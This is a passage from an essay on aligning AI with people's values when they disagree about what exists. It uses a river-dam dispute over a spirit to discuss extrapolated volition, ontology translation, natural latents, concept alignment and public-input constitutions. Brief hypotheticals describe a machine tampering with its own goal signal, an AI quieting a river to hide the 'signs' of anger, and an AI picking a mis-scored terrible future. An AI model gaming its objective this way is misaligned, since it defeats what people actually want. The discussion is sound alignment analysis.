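Some believers might object to the whole procedure. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that people would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. An AI that learned this should stop early and do no harm. He also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligent AI and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and asks what advice they would give an atheist in the same position. They could not persuade him to study the Qur'an or count only Muslims, but they could ask him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate everyone in the world. Yudkowsky says he follows this advice.

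The terrorists in this story accept the plan partly because they think a better-informed humanity would come to see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky considers letting someone inspect the result before the AI acts, but he would not want the terrorists to discover that everyone ends up an atheist. So each side may agree to the plan because it expects to win, and they cannot both be right. Mongin would call that agreement spuriously unanimous, like the votes for his bridge. Both sides do have one sound reason to agree, since the procedure protects each of them against its own errors, but someone who is certain of their faith has little use for that protection.

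### Who certifies the beliefs

Anyone can open Fred's boxes, but no inspection that Ana and Ben both accept would settle whether a spirit lives in the pool. The same procedure would correct Ana if the AI shared Ben's world model, and Ben if it shared Ana's. Ana could fairly say that, under this method, the AI decides the dispute before considering anybody's values.

A defender can reply that the AI need not decide whether the spirit exists. On the utilities used earlier for Ana's doubts, she prefers the pool whenever she gives the spirit a probability below about 0.18, so the AI would only have to show that the evidence supports a lower probability. But Ana may disagree about what counts as evidence if she gives weight to dreams or the testimony of elders. Brandt's test has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose which information is relevant before the person pictures it, and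 that choice can depend on a view about what exists.

The defender could add that every public decision about a river relies on some model of the water, and that ignoring the best model also takes a side. That is a good reason to use the hydrologist's model to predict floods, but rewriting Ana's scores needs a further argument.

Harsanyi's treatment of drug addiction suggests how he might respond. He holds that an addict's true interest lies in whatever the addict decides after reflecting carefully on the facts, even if that is to keep using the drug. Suppose Ana reflects just as carefully on all the evidence about the spirit and still believes in it. If being informed only means having weighed the evidence, her row stays at 0, 90, 100, and the correction has not produced a shared picture. To get 100, 80, 0, the AI must also require her to reach the right conclusion.

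Yudkowsky has a rule for ordinary life that would protect Ana. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should leave it there, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky says that different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, and he also requires it to extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated and to leave out any desire they would not want included. But the present Ana would refuse an extrapolation that began by removing her belief in the spirit. The corrected Ana might agree to it, but consulting her assumes that the correction was legitimate.

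### Would the corrected Ana know what is good for Ana?

Many philosophers have defined a person's good as what that person would want with full information. David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb criticised this view in articles published in 1994 and 1995. Sobel argues that a fully informed judge would have to know each life from the inside, but some kinds of experience exclude others. Someone who knows every way of living cannot also know what it is like to grow up in a closed community without knowing any other way of life. The corrected Ana, who no longer believes in the spirit, may likewise be badly placed to judge what living beside it meant to her. Rosati argues that taking in so much information would change a person's character, so it is unclear why the real person should defer to what the changed one wants.

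The defender can say that the AI has to change only one of Ana's beliefs, as with Ron's medicine. This reply is fair if little else depends on her belief in the spirit. It is less convincing in Demski's ghost case, where one belief about ancestors supports a person's honesty, hard work and duties to relatives.

In another reply, the philosopher Peter Railton asks what the informed person would want for their uninformed self. An informed Ana would know that the real Ana will keep believing and will suffer if somebody builds a dam at the pool, so she might choose the upstream dam out of kindness. This makes the advice more relevant to the real Ana, but the total of 300 may no longer hold, since it assumed that she would choose the pool.

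### The order of learning

Trott's online essay *Alignment* (2024) proposes telling an AI to do what a person would have wanted after careful thought. A commenter on the essay collected many objections to this kind of extrapolation. One, first made in 2008, is that the result may depend on the order in which a person hears the arguments, and even on their mood. Another, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that there is no standard way to make a person more intelligent, so whoever runs the procedure must choose one.

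For instance, Ana might study the river's ecology while she still believes in the spirit, and come to love the pool for its own sake. If she later lost the belief, she might still oppose a dam there. If she lost it first, she might see the same ecology the way Ben does and want the better site. Both versions of Ana would end up with the same true beliefs but different rows, so correcting people's beliefs does not determine what they will value.

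Two replies to that comment accept much of this. One commenter grants that there is no single best answer but says people would love many possible futures, so picking any of them would be a very good outcome. That works better for distant futures than for choosing between two dam sites on a river when people care which one is used. The other commenter suggests extrapolating only modestly, to someone perhaps twice as clever with more time and information, because the results should be stable over that range. That would help with Yudkowsky's problem of distance, but it would not settle Ana's case, because her two histories differ by very little thinking.

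### When the correction reaches the values themselves

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) raise a difficulty for any AI that follows people's preferences, including corrected ones. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped some or all of our values but does not track moral truth, so those values are unjustified. Dale and Saad compare this to learning that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief might still be true by luck, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

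Some of these arguments are local, such as the attempts Dale and Saad cite to debunk egoism, the preference for one's own species and the desire for retribution. Others are global and target all moral values. If a global argument is sound and leaves no way to correct our values, the AI has nothing trustworthy to extrapolate. Telling it to follow the true moral theory would not help, because the judgment that it should do so is also a product of evolution.

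This affects Ben and Chloe as much as Ana. An AI that gives everyone all the relevant facts must tell them where their values came from, and they might give up some of those values as a result. The defender could limit the correction to facts about the river, but somebody would have to decide where that limit falls. Showing that people tend to see spirits whether or not there are any would remove one reason for Ana's belief, but it would not show that there are no spirits in the pool, so the AI would still need a probability that there are.

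Dale and Saad do not claim that the arguments succeed. They think global ones are the least plausible, since rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than giving up a large part of one's beliefs. Some philosophers avoid the threat by holding that moral facts depend on our attitudes, as facts about etiquette do. But Dale and Saad say even an unsound argument could matter by making designers less confident or by changing the values of an AI that found it convincing. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which rival moral views share influence.

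### Demski's answer

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski rejects the assumption that the AI should decide for people how to treat a lost referent. He argues that people have preferences about this and that the AI should learn them. From Ana's point of view, an AI that combines her values with its own beliefs is not serving her. Demski compares this to an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. If you don't share that belief, you won't trust its plans, even if it understands your values perfectly.

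He proposes that the AI use the person's own starting assumptions along with their values. If those assumptions would lead the person to trust the AI's model, an AI that started from them would trust it too, so nothing is lost. He means the assumptions people would endorse on reflection, not those their behaviour reveals, which are often poor. People already have experience of finding that things they value don't exist, and the AI should learn which ways of handling the loss they approve of.

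This gives an AI somewhere to look for the missing part of Ana's row. Her tradition may include views about what people owe a pool after its spirit has left, and she may accept them. Wentworth replied that a general method for matching variables between models is probably possible, provided it can report an error when there is no match, as with ghosts. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle those errors.

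Demski's answer lets Ana and Ben each trust how the AI treats their own values, but it also loses what made correction attractive, which was a common picture of the river in which to combine those values. Ana does not think that the spirit is missing, so an AI that starts from her assumptions will probably keep her row at 0, 90, 100. Ben's assumptions will keep his at 100, 80, 0.

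## Translate everyone's values into shared variables

Another approach is to look for a shared description of the river without correcting anyone's beliefs. If the AI can match each variable in Ana's world model with something in Ben's, it can restate her values in terms that he accepts.

### Moving a goal from an old model to a new one

An early method of this kind concerns a single agent that changes its mind about what exists. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines a machine that starts out with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. Defining the goal by the machine's sense data would avoid the problem, since those stay the same in any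 model. But builders usually want a machine to change the world, and a machine whose goal is to produce a certain signal may tamper with the signal.

The paper's solution maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one. If φ is this map and U gives the utility of each old state, then the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The map may also assign a new state probabilities over several old states, in which case the new state's utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

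To find φ, de Blanc assumes that both models have the same possible actions and observations. Each model lists hidden states, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability that a state produces a given observation. A computer then searches for φ and for a companion rule from old states to new ones, so that either model can be used in place of the other. If someone translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the prediction back, the translated prediction should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions about observations should also match as closely as possible. The search uses only the models' structure, not the names of the states.

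In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of 10 searches, φ matched the ends with the ends, the new second place with the old second and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as one would hope. If the four old places had instead been worth 0, 10, 20 and 30, the five new ones would be worth 0, 10, about 15, 20 and 30, because the new middle place gets roughly the average of the old second and third.

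Translation loses some information. De Blanc reports that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the new middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. A later critic considered an agent that wants to be as far along a line as possible and discovers that the line has 100 positions instead of 10. Matching each new position with one old position makes utility rise in ten steps instead of smoothly. Using probabilities can smooth the steps, but whether the agent wants utility to rise smoothly or in steps depends on preferences that its old utility function doesn't contain.

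We can apply the method to two people by treating Ana's model as the old one and Ben's as the new one. Suppose that in Ana's model the spirit's state depends only on the dam, so that the spirit is content without one, slightly harmed by a dam upstream and homeless if the dam is at the pool. Her model and Ben's then have the same three states with the same observations. Since names don't matter, φ matches them perfectly, and Ana's scores of 0, 90 and 100 pass into Ben's model unchanged. The computer has in effect treated "the spirit is homeless" as another name for "there is a dam at the pool", and nothing in the result shows that the spirit has been left out.

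If the spirit's mood also varied in ways that left no trace, Ben's model would have one state where Ana's has two, and φ would split that state between Ana's content and angry states. So this method always produces an answer. To report an error in cases like ghosts, as Wentworth wants, it would need a test of whether a match exists.

### When a translation is certain to exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supplies such a test. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, but their models may contain different hidden variables. Alice wants to be certain that her hidden variable, Λ (lambda), is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses. Anyone who knew the value of his could then work out the value of hers.

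The setup requires Alice and Bob to agree on observables, meaning that they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. It also requires each agent's hidden variable to meet a condition called mediation. For Alice this is

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

so that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The hidden variable accounts for everything that the observations have in common. If someone rolls a die with an unknown bias, for example, early rolls help to predict later ones only because they give information about the bias.

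Redundancy is the further condition that each observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, almost any small patch of the frame shows the frame's colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. Their example from physics is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any one region of the gas gives the temperature, so the temperature satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

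They prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when Λ is a natural latent. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each contain Λ, so Λ is part of what they have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain Λ too. In the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. If Λ is a function of every variable he might use, it must therefore be a function of X₁. By the same argument it must be a function of X₂, so Λ satisfies redundancy.

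Exact natural latents are rare, because the two observations must share a fact that each reveals perfectly and have nothing else in common. The theorem therefore allows for errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most m bits, and at most r bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after seeing either observation alone, then someone who knows Bob's variable has at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Λ.

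For instance, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She starts out thinking every bias is equally likely. The two batches almost always have the same majority and tend to differ only if the coin is close to fair. After seeing one batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The coin's bias accounts exactly for the connection between the batches, so m is 0. By the theorem, someone who thinks only in terms of bias can work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

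The requirement that Alice and Bob agree on observables is harder to relax. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), the same researchers consider a million-bit message sent down a line. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because evidence as strong as 50 heads in a row would change either agent's mind. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole message, while the second agent's is empty, because in its view the input and output share no information. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to choose natural latents that limits such differences, but the limit gets looser as the number of variables grows, and they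 call it mediocre. Some readers doubted that this sensitivity to small differences was a defect, because a short paper about one decisive experiment can also change the categories a scientist uses.

### Gauges and dreams

The river's water level is an ordinary variable that passes the test. Ana and Ben expect the same readings from two gauges on opposite banks. Once the true level is known, the gauges' remaining errors are unrelated, and either gauge gives the level to the nearest ten centimetres unless the level is close to a rounding boundary. The rounded level is therefore an approximate natural latent, so Ben could work out Ana's water level from any hidden variable he uses to explain why the gauges agree.

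The spirit's mood fails the test if nothing people can observe depends on it, or if only one kind of observation does, such as the dreams of a single elder. Ana needs two separate observations that are each enough to determine the mood.

Suppose elders in two villages who never speak to each other have bad dreams on the same nights, and Ana thinks the spirit's anger causes the dreams in both places. Ben has noticed the coincidence too and expects it to continue, but he thinks the elders sleep badly because the river is loud on those nights. If the dreams are reliable enough, all the conditions hold. By the theorem, Ana's variable is a function of Ben's, so someone who knew only whether the river was loud could say whether Ana's spirit was angry.

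The theorem gives Ana no guarantee where she and Ben make different predictions. If she believes that a ritual brings rain the next day, they disagree about that day's rainfall. Wentworth and Lorell allow agents to disagree about other observables, so the gauges still qualify when nobody has performed a ritual. But rain raises the river, so after a ritual Ana and Ben also expect different gauge readings, and the theorem no longer covers even the water level. They can still both understand what a water level is, since the theorem gives conditions that guarantee a translation and does not rule one out in other cases.

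### Whether the value comes with the variable

If the spirit's anger translates as a loud river, it is not obvious how to translate Ana's wish for a calm spirit. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about probabilities, not utilities. An AI that attached her utilities to Ben's variable would try to make the river quieter, perhaps by lining its banks. Ana would think the AI had hidden the signs of anger and left the spirit as angry as before.

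Attaching the old value to the new variable seems harmless for temperature. Someone who wants a warm house doesn't object when they learn that warmth is the motion of molecules, because they accept that the two are the same thing. But Ana doesn't accept that her spirit's anger is a noise. Her values carry over only if she agrees that the two are the same, and she doesn't have to agree just because the probabilities match.

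The match is also guaranteed only under conditions where Ana and Ben make the same predictions. They agreed about ordinary nights, but if somebody quietens the river, Ben expects the bad dreams to stop and Ana expects them to continue. The guarantee then no longer applies. The disagreement would at least be useful, since the next few months would be evidence for one of them.

An early critic of AI designs that learn values over one model and act on another raised a more general worry. Such an AI searches possible futures for the one with the best translated score, so the translation must be right for nearly all of them. If it wrongly scores even one terrible future as excellent, the AI may choose that future. The critic expected the most trouble with concepts that matter to people but may not help anyone predict anything, such as autonomy.

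Wentworth expected that a good method would report few errors in practice, even with current kinds of AI. If it reported an error for Ana's spirit, that would at least stop the AI from lining the riverbanks. But the AI still couldn't take her wish into account, because the wish would have no counterpart in the shared picture.

The reviewer of Wentworth's essay who proposed a loose outline of the world would prevent such errors by including the map from the start. The outline lists states, gives each a reward, and leaves partly open how likely each state is to lead to another. A detailed picture must keep its probabilities within the range the outline allows, and each of its states gets the reward of the outline state it belongs to. The person can change their mind about anything except the outline. Like Demski, the reviewer wants the AI to start from the person's own beliefs, but says it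 could still do better than the person because it would have other ways of observing and acting, such as using a computer.

Ana's outline might have an entry for harm to anyone who lives in the pool. In her detailed picture, a dam at the pool makes this harm severe. In Ben's picture nobody lives there, so the harm is zero and her scores become 100, 80 and 0. That gives the AI more information than Wentworth's error message would, but it still has to decide how probable each picture is. Ana and Ben disagree about that, so the impossibility theorems apply again. Ana might also object that she cares about this spirit, not about whoever happens to live in the pool. Another critic has pointed out that a machine with its beliefs and values in one fixed ontology can never leave it. If that ontology is poor, the machine will become confused or force everything it sees into its terms.

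### Working out which concepts someone uses

All of this assumes the AI already knows Ana's variables. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to learn a person's values from their behaviour, assumes the person sees the situation as the observer does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of someone standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes the person understands bicycle lanes may conclude that they want to be hit. Rane and colleagues therefore jointly infer the person's rewards and the simplified picture the person is using.

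They also show how costly it can be to leave out the simplified picture. The resulting loss can be as large as

γR / (1 − γ)² × d

where R is the largest reward, d measures how far the person's picture of what actions do differs from the truth, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9 the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90. At 0.99 it is 9,900, so small misunderstandings can matter a great deal when someone plans far ahead.

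The experiment used three mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Some blocks had pale squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers either knew about the notches or took every block to be solid, and preferred either pink or yellow, which made four kinds of walker. A walker who preferred pink but didn't know about the notches went to pink in one maze and yellow in the other two. The standard method wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this walker preferred yellow. The method that also inferred how the walker pictured the maze correctly inferred a preference for pink.

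Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. For the difficult walker, 70% inferred the right preference, and for each of the other three, 98% or 99% did. People's judgments had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one. The 70% is better evidence than these correlations, which rest on only four kinds of walker, but the participants' instructions had explained that some walkers might not notice the notches. The researchers also told their program which feature people might miss, and they accept that this would not be enough outside a maze.

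The walkers' picture leaves out notches that are really there, whereas Ben thinks Ana's picture contains something that doesn't exist. The observer has a word for everything the walkers care about, and they would presumably be glad if someone pointed out the shortcut. An AI could still use the method with Ana if its candidate pictures included one with a spirit. It could infer from her gifts at the pool and the long way she walks round it that she wants the spirit left in peace. The AI would then understand her value in her own terms but still have no translation for it.

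### Whether minds arrive at the same concepts

How far translation can go depends on how many of people's variables match. Wentworth and Lorell think that a large degree of convergence is normal. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the words could refer to. Researchers have found many human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers have had some success in merging parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem may explain why. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two observations share, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one from the other would tend to represent it.

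Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that covers a whole set of hidden variables at once. Each variable is labelled with the observations it helps explain. The sequel, *Condensation and Relevance*, compares these labels to a library's card catalogue, which tells a reader what to fetch for a given purpose. In a good arrangement, the variables fetched for any group of observations contain little more information than the observations themselves. If two agents both have perfect arrangements, each agent's version of a concept, together with the more general concepts above it, can be worked out from the other's version. But an arrangement can be perfect only if each observation alone determines every hidden variable that bears on it, and the theory would also fail for a spirit whose mood shows in no observation.

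Work on machine learning suggests the same. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that the concepts behind a set of data can be recovered without assuming what kind of concepts they are, as long as the data contain classes that differ enough. They can also recover some of the concepts when the conditions hold only in part. The result is about concepts that shape the data, so it applies to Ana's spirit only if the spirit affects something people record.

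Others are less confident about convergence. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind wolves in photographs. It also warns that two systems can have similar internal representations without using the concepts in the same way. People's concepts differ too. A young child who sees juice poured from a short glass into a tall one believes that there is now more juice, which makes it hard for the child and an adult to agree on fair shares, even though both watched the same pouring. The child will eventually learn the adult's concept of volume. Another critic of natural latents thinks that there are far too many of them, since every obscure species of microbe would supply some, and that the theory doesn't pick out the ones people care about. The reply is that some latents are natural over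 much larger parts of the world than others, though how much of the world a latent covers is a poor guide to what Ana values.

People can also converge on a concept because their minds work alike, whether or not it refers to anything real. The Pew survey found that belief that nature can have spirits is common in many countries, so the river spirit is a concept many cultures have converged on. Ana could offer this as evidence that her variable refers to something real. Ben could reply that people tend to see spirits whether or not there are any.

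## Rely on ordinary language as the common ground

Ana and Ben have no shared variable for the spirit, but they can still talk about it. Ben knows that it lives in the pool, that Ana leaves gifts for it and that she thinks a dam there would ruin its home. He can know this without believing in the spirit, just as people who don't believe in vampires know that vampires avoid sunlight. Some people therefore think that a shared ontology is unnecessary, since people already share a language and an AI that has learned it can work with what they say.

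### Knowing what people mean

Large language models make this view more attractive. They learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in large amounts of human writing. Believers write about offerings to spirits and the fear of offending them, while unbelievers write about folklore and superstition. To predict both, a model has to keep track of how each group uses "spirit", which it can do whether or not spirits exist. Natural latents are less useful here because they guarantee Ana a match only if separate observations each reveal the spirit's mood.

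Defenders of this view add that the AI's picture of the world doesn't have to resemble ours, as long as the AI knows what people mean when they refer to things in theirs. Suppose a farmer who is thinking of giving up meat asks whether animals have souls, and the AI's world model contains no souls. The AI can work out that the farmer probably wants to know whether animals suffer, or whether killing them is wrong, and can answer that. A priest who asks the same question may want to know about heaven. If the AI can't tell what someone means, it can ask.

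Some defenders also expect few hard cases. They argue that major upheavals in science have become rarer, so today's concepts probably fit the world fairly well. Critics reply that good predictions do not show that a theory is right about what exists, and that physicists were also confident just before the upheavals of the early twentieth century. Hard cases are also not rare among the public, as Pew's survey on spirits in nature showed.

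An older doubt is whether using the same words is enough. Rane and colleagues recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does would fit all three meanings. Rane and colleagues conclude that a machine's fluent use of our words doesn't show that it has our concepts.

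The difference hardly matters in practice for rabbits, but it could for the river. Ana's "spirit of the pool" might be a being that lives in the water, or the pool itself, regarded as alive. Her gifts and most of her remarks would fit both. But the difference would matter if someone drained the pool, because a being might move and the pool could not. An AI could ask Ana which she means, and this is the best feature of the language approach. Rane and colleagues accept that people who mean different things by "love" or "democracy" can use their shared language to reach a clearer understanding. But Ana may never have thought about the question, and then an AI could not find her answer by reading more.

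Even if we know what Ana means, we also have to decide what to do if she is wrong. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth says the difficulty he describes doesn't apply to an AI that purely imitates humans, though it would have other problems, mostly because humans have shortcomings, especially in groups. A language model that has only learned to predict text comes close to this description. It could write what Ana and Ben would each say about the dam, but it would still need a way to reach a decision from their answers.

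### Training a model on sentences that people accept

One way to rely on ordinary language is to let people vote on sentences. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result using Constitutional AI. In this method, developers give a language model a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model writes pairs of responses, picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and learns to favour responses like it.

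Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They kept only people who had recently read or talked about generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, a participant could add a statement for others to vote on. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

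Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. Each statement s then received a score for agreement across the groups:

score(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

P(agree | group 1, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group 1 agrees with statement s. A score of 1 means everyone in both groups agrees, and a score of 0 means nobody in at least one group does. The researchers kept statements that scored above 0.723. This required about 85% support in both groups, though higher support in one could make up for lower support in the other. They chose this cut-off because it gave 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was using at the time.

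They merged similar statements into 75 principles, worded as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that it was still an open question how closely such a model follows a particular principle in its constitution.

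The two constitutions give some idea of how such sentences would treat Ana. The version of Anthropic's list that the researchers used favoured responses that respect freedom of religion, are unlikely to offend people from non-Western traditions, and don't imply that the AI has religious beliefs. These principles cover how a model should speak to Ana, but not whether it should plan a dam as if her spirit exists. Voters on the public's list rejected the suggestion that "AI should be an ordained minister", but the list included principles about accepting people of all religions and keeping to facts rather than opinion. Ben could take the principle about facts to mean leaving out the spirit, while Ana could take it to mean including the spirit, since she regards it as a fact.

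How the model interprets such a principle therefore matters. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. Huang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that evidence can settle the first kind of question, while the second is more subjective. Ana and Ben disagree partly about whether a question about the spirit belongs with the moon landing or with politics.

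*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. Multiplying the groups' probabilities is meant to prevent this, but it protects a minority only if the software puts it in its own group. Suppose 50 of the valley's 1,000 people share Ana's belief, and everyone else agrees with the statement that the pool is the best place for a dam. If the software puts the 50 in a group of their own, the statement scores about 0. If it groups them with 450 others, 90% of that group still agrees, and the statement passes easily with a score of 0.9.

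The sorting depends on the votes, which depend on the statements people see. Huang and colleagues started their process with 21 statements of their own, because without examples people were confused about what to write. One was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, but none mentioned religion, souls or spirits. The researchers think their choice of starting statements made little difference, which is plausible given that there were 275 statements. If a water company in the valley started the vote with statements about cost and flood risk, the believers might never appear as a separate group unless enough people added statements about the spirit.

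### Statements that a model writes

A language model can also write the statements. In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, a model drafts statements for a group and predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the rankings, and the members criticise the result so that the model can improve it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate public decision, and uses a lottery that favours tokens with a high product of the participants' utilities.

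Both methods look for one statement for everybody. Fish and colleagues instead produce a short list, or slate, whose statements may contradict each other. In August 2024 they tested their method on the topic of abortion, with a sample of 100 US residents that matched the population by gender and 2020 vote. The participants answered open questions, summarised their own position, and rated five sample statements from 0 to 6.

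The language model GPT-4o was then used to predict how a given participant would rate a new statement and to write statements that a chosen group would rate highly. The procedure first looks for a statement that 20 of the 100 participants will all rate as highly as possible. It assigns the statement to those 20, sets them aside and repeats the search among the remaining people until it has five statements. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model does both tasks perfectly, no 20 people could all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

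The model's predictions missed the true rating by 0.93 points on average, though it put pairs of different ratings in the right order 87% of the time. The researchers then showed the slate to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible overall. Of the 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The matching helped, since each person rated ten statements, five from this slate and five from a second one, and only the rating of the assigned statement counted. The average rating was 5.31 for the assigned statements and 2.74 for all ten. Under the same matching, the second slate, which GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for five statements, had 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well".

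The abortion slate shows that people can use ordinary language to explain their positions to each other even when they disagree partly about what exists. One of its five statements opposes most abortions because of "the sanctity of human life starting from conception". Three others treat abortion as a private matter of health care and don't mention the fetus. The fifth would allow abortion in certain cases without specifying when a human life with full moral claims begins. Supporters of each statement could understand the others without anyone having to translate "sanctity" into terms that the other side accepts.

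Such a slate would include Ana's view. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, limit the slate's total length and give each group a share of the words proportional to its size. With a limit of 100 words, Ana could use 33 for a statement about the spirit, and Ben and Chloe could use 66 to argue for the pool. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's predictions get worse. However, a slate describes a disagreement, and the valley's residents would still have to choose where to build.

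Using a model to write the statements also means relying on its ratings of which people are alike. To find people who might agree, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each participant's answers as a list of points. They drew 50 points at random from all the lists and had the model rate how closely each participant's views matched each point. The model then wrote statements for groups of participants with similar ratings. If one in every 100 points from the valley mentioned the spirit, a random draw of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time. The model might then group Ana with the angler who opposes the dam for the sake of the fish, and write them a statement about leaving the pool undisturbed. Both would agree with it, but the record would not mention the spirit.

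The instructions to the model have a similar effect. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4o to include points on which a group's members probably agree and to leave out anything that any of them fundamentally rejects. If the group included both Ana and Ben, that would rule out mentioning the spirit. They also suggest a safeguard: let people vote on each other's own statements alongside the model's slate, and adopt the slate only if none of those statements shows that the slate neglects a large enough group. Everyone would then see Ana's own words, but her statement could block the slate only if enough people supported it.

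### The ontology a model starts from

A model's prediction of what Ana would say may rest on a poor picture of her. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) studied what chatbots assume about what exists by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard 14 questions, such as "What is a human?" GPT-4 and Bard gave several definitions, including biological and cultural ones, but all of these definitions started from the human as a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western ontologies. All four chatbots considered alternatives to their first answers only when explicitly prompted.

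The chatbots also described traditions at different levels of detail. They tended to list Western schools of thought one by one but often grouped others into broad classes such as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies". Sometimes they were more specific, as when Bard and GPT-4 mentioned Asase Yaa, the Earth mother of Akan cosmology in West Africa. Haghighi and colleagues also asked a newer model, GPT-4o, for pictures of trees. Adding that the request came from someone in Iran did not change the basic picture much. It still showed a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots.

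This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the researchers asked each chatbot each question only once, did not intend a systematic audit, and used systems now several generations old. It still weakens one part of the case for language. The defender is right that a model trained on everyone's writing has learned how believers use "spirit", but Haghighi and colleagues found that a model can have such knowledge and still not use it unless asked. An AI that starts from the single trunk may write the opening statements, judge which people are similar and predict Ana's ratings without ever using what it has learned about river spirits.

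People can build the same kind of assumption into software around a model. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulated town in which 25 characters controlled by a language model remember events, reflect on them and make plans. The software scores each memory for importance, but it scores only events from the characters' waking hours, not dreams or visions. If an AI used such characters to predict how villagers would vote on the dam, it would leave out the elders' dreams that Ana takes as signs of the spirit's anger. The model might understand those dreams, but the designers would have decided not to count them as events.

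Prompting can help, and an AI advising the valley could be told to consider Ana's tradition. But Haghighi and colleagues found that chatbots prompted this way tended to produce caricatures. It is probably better to ask Ana, because she can correct a false picture of herself, which a simulated Ana can't do.

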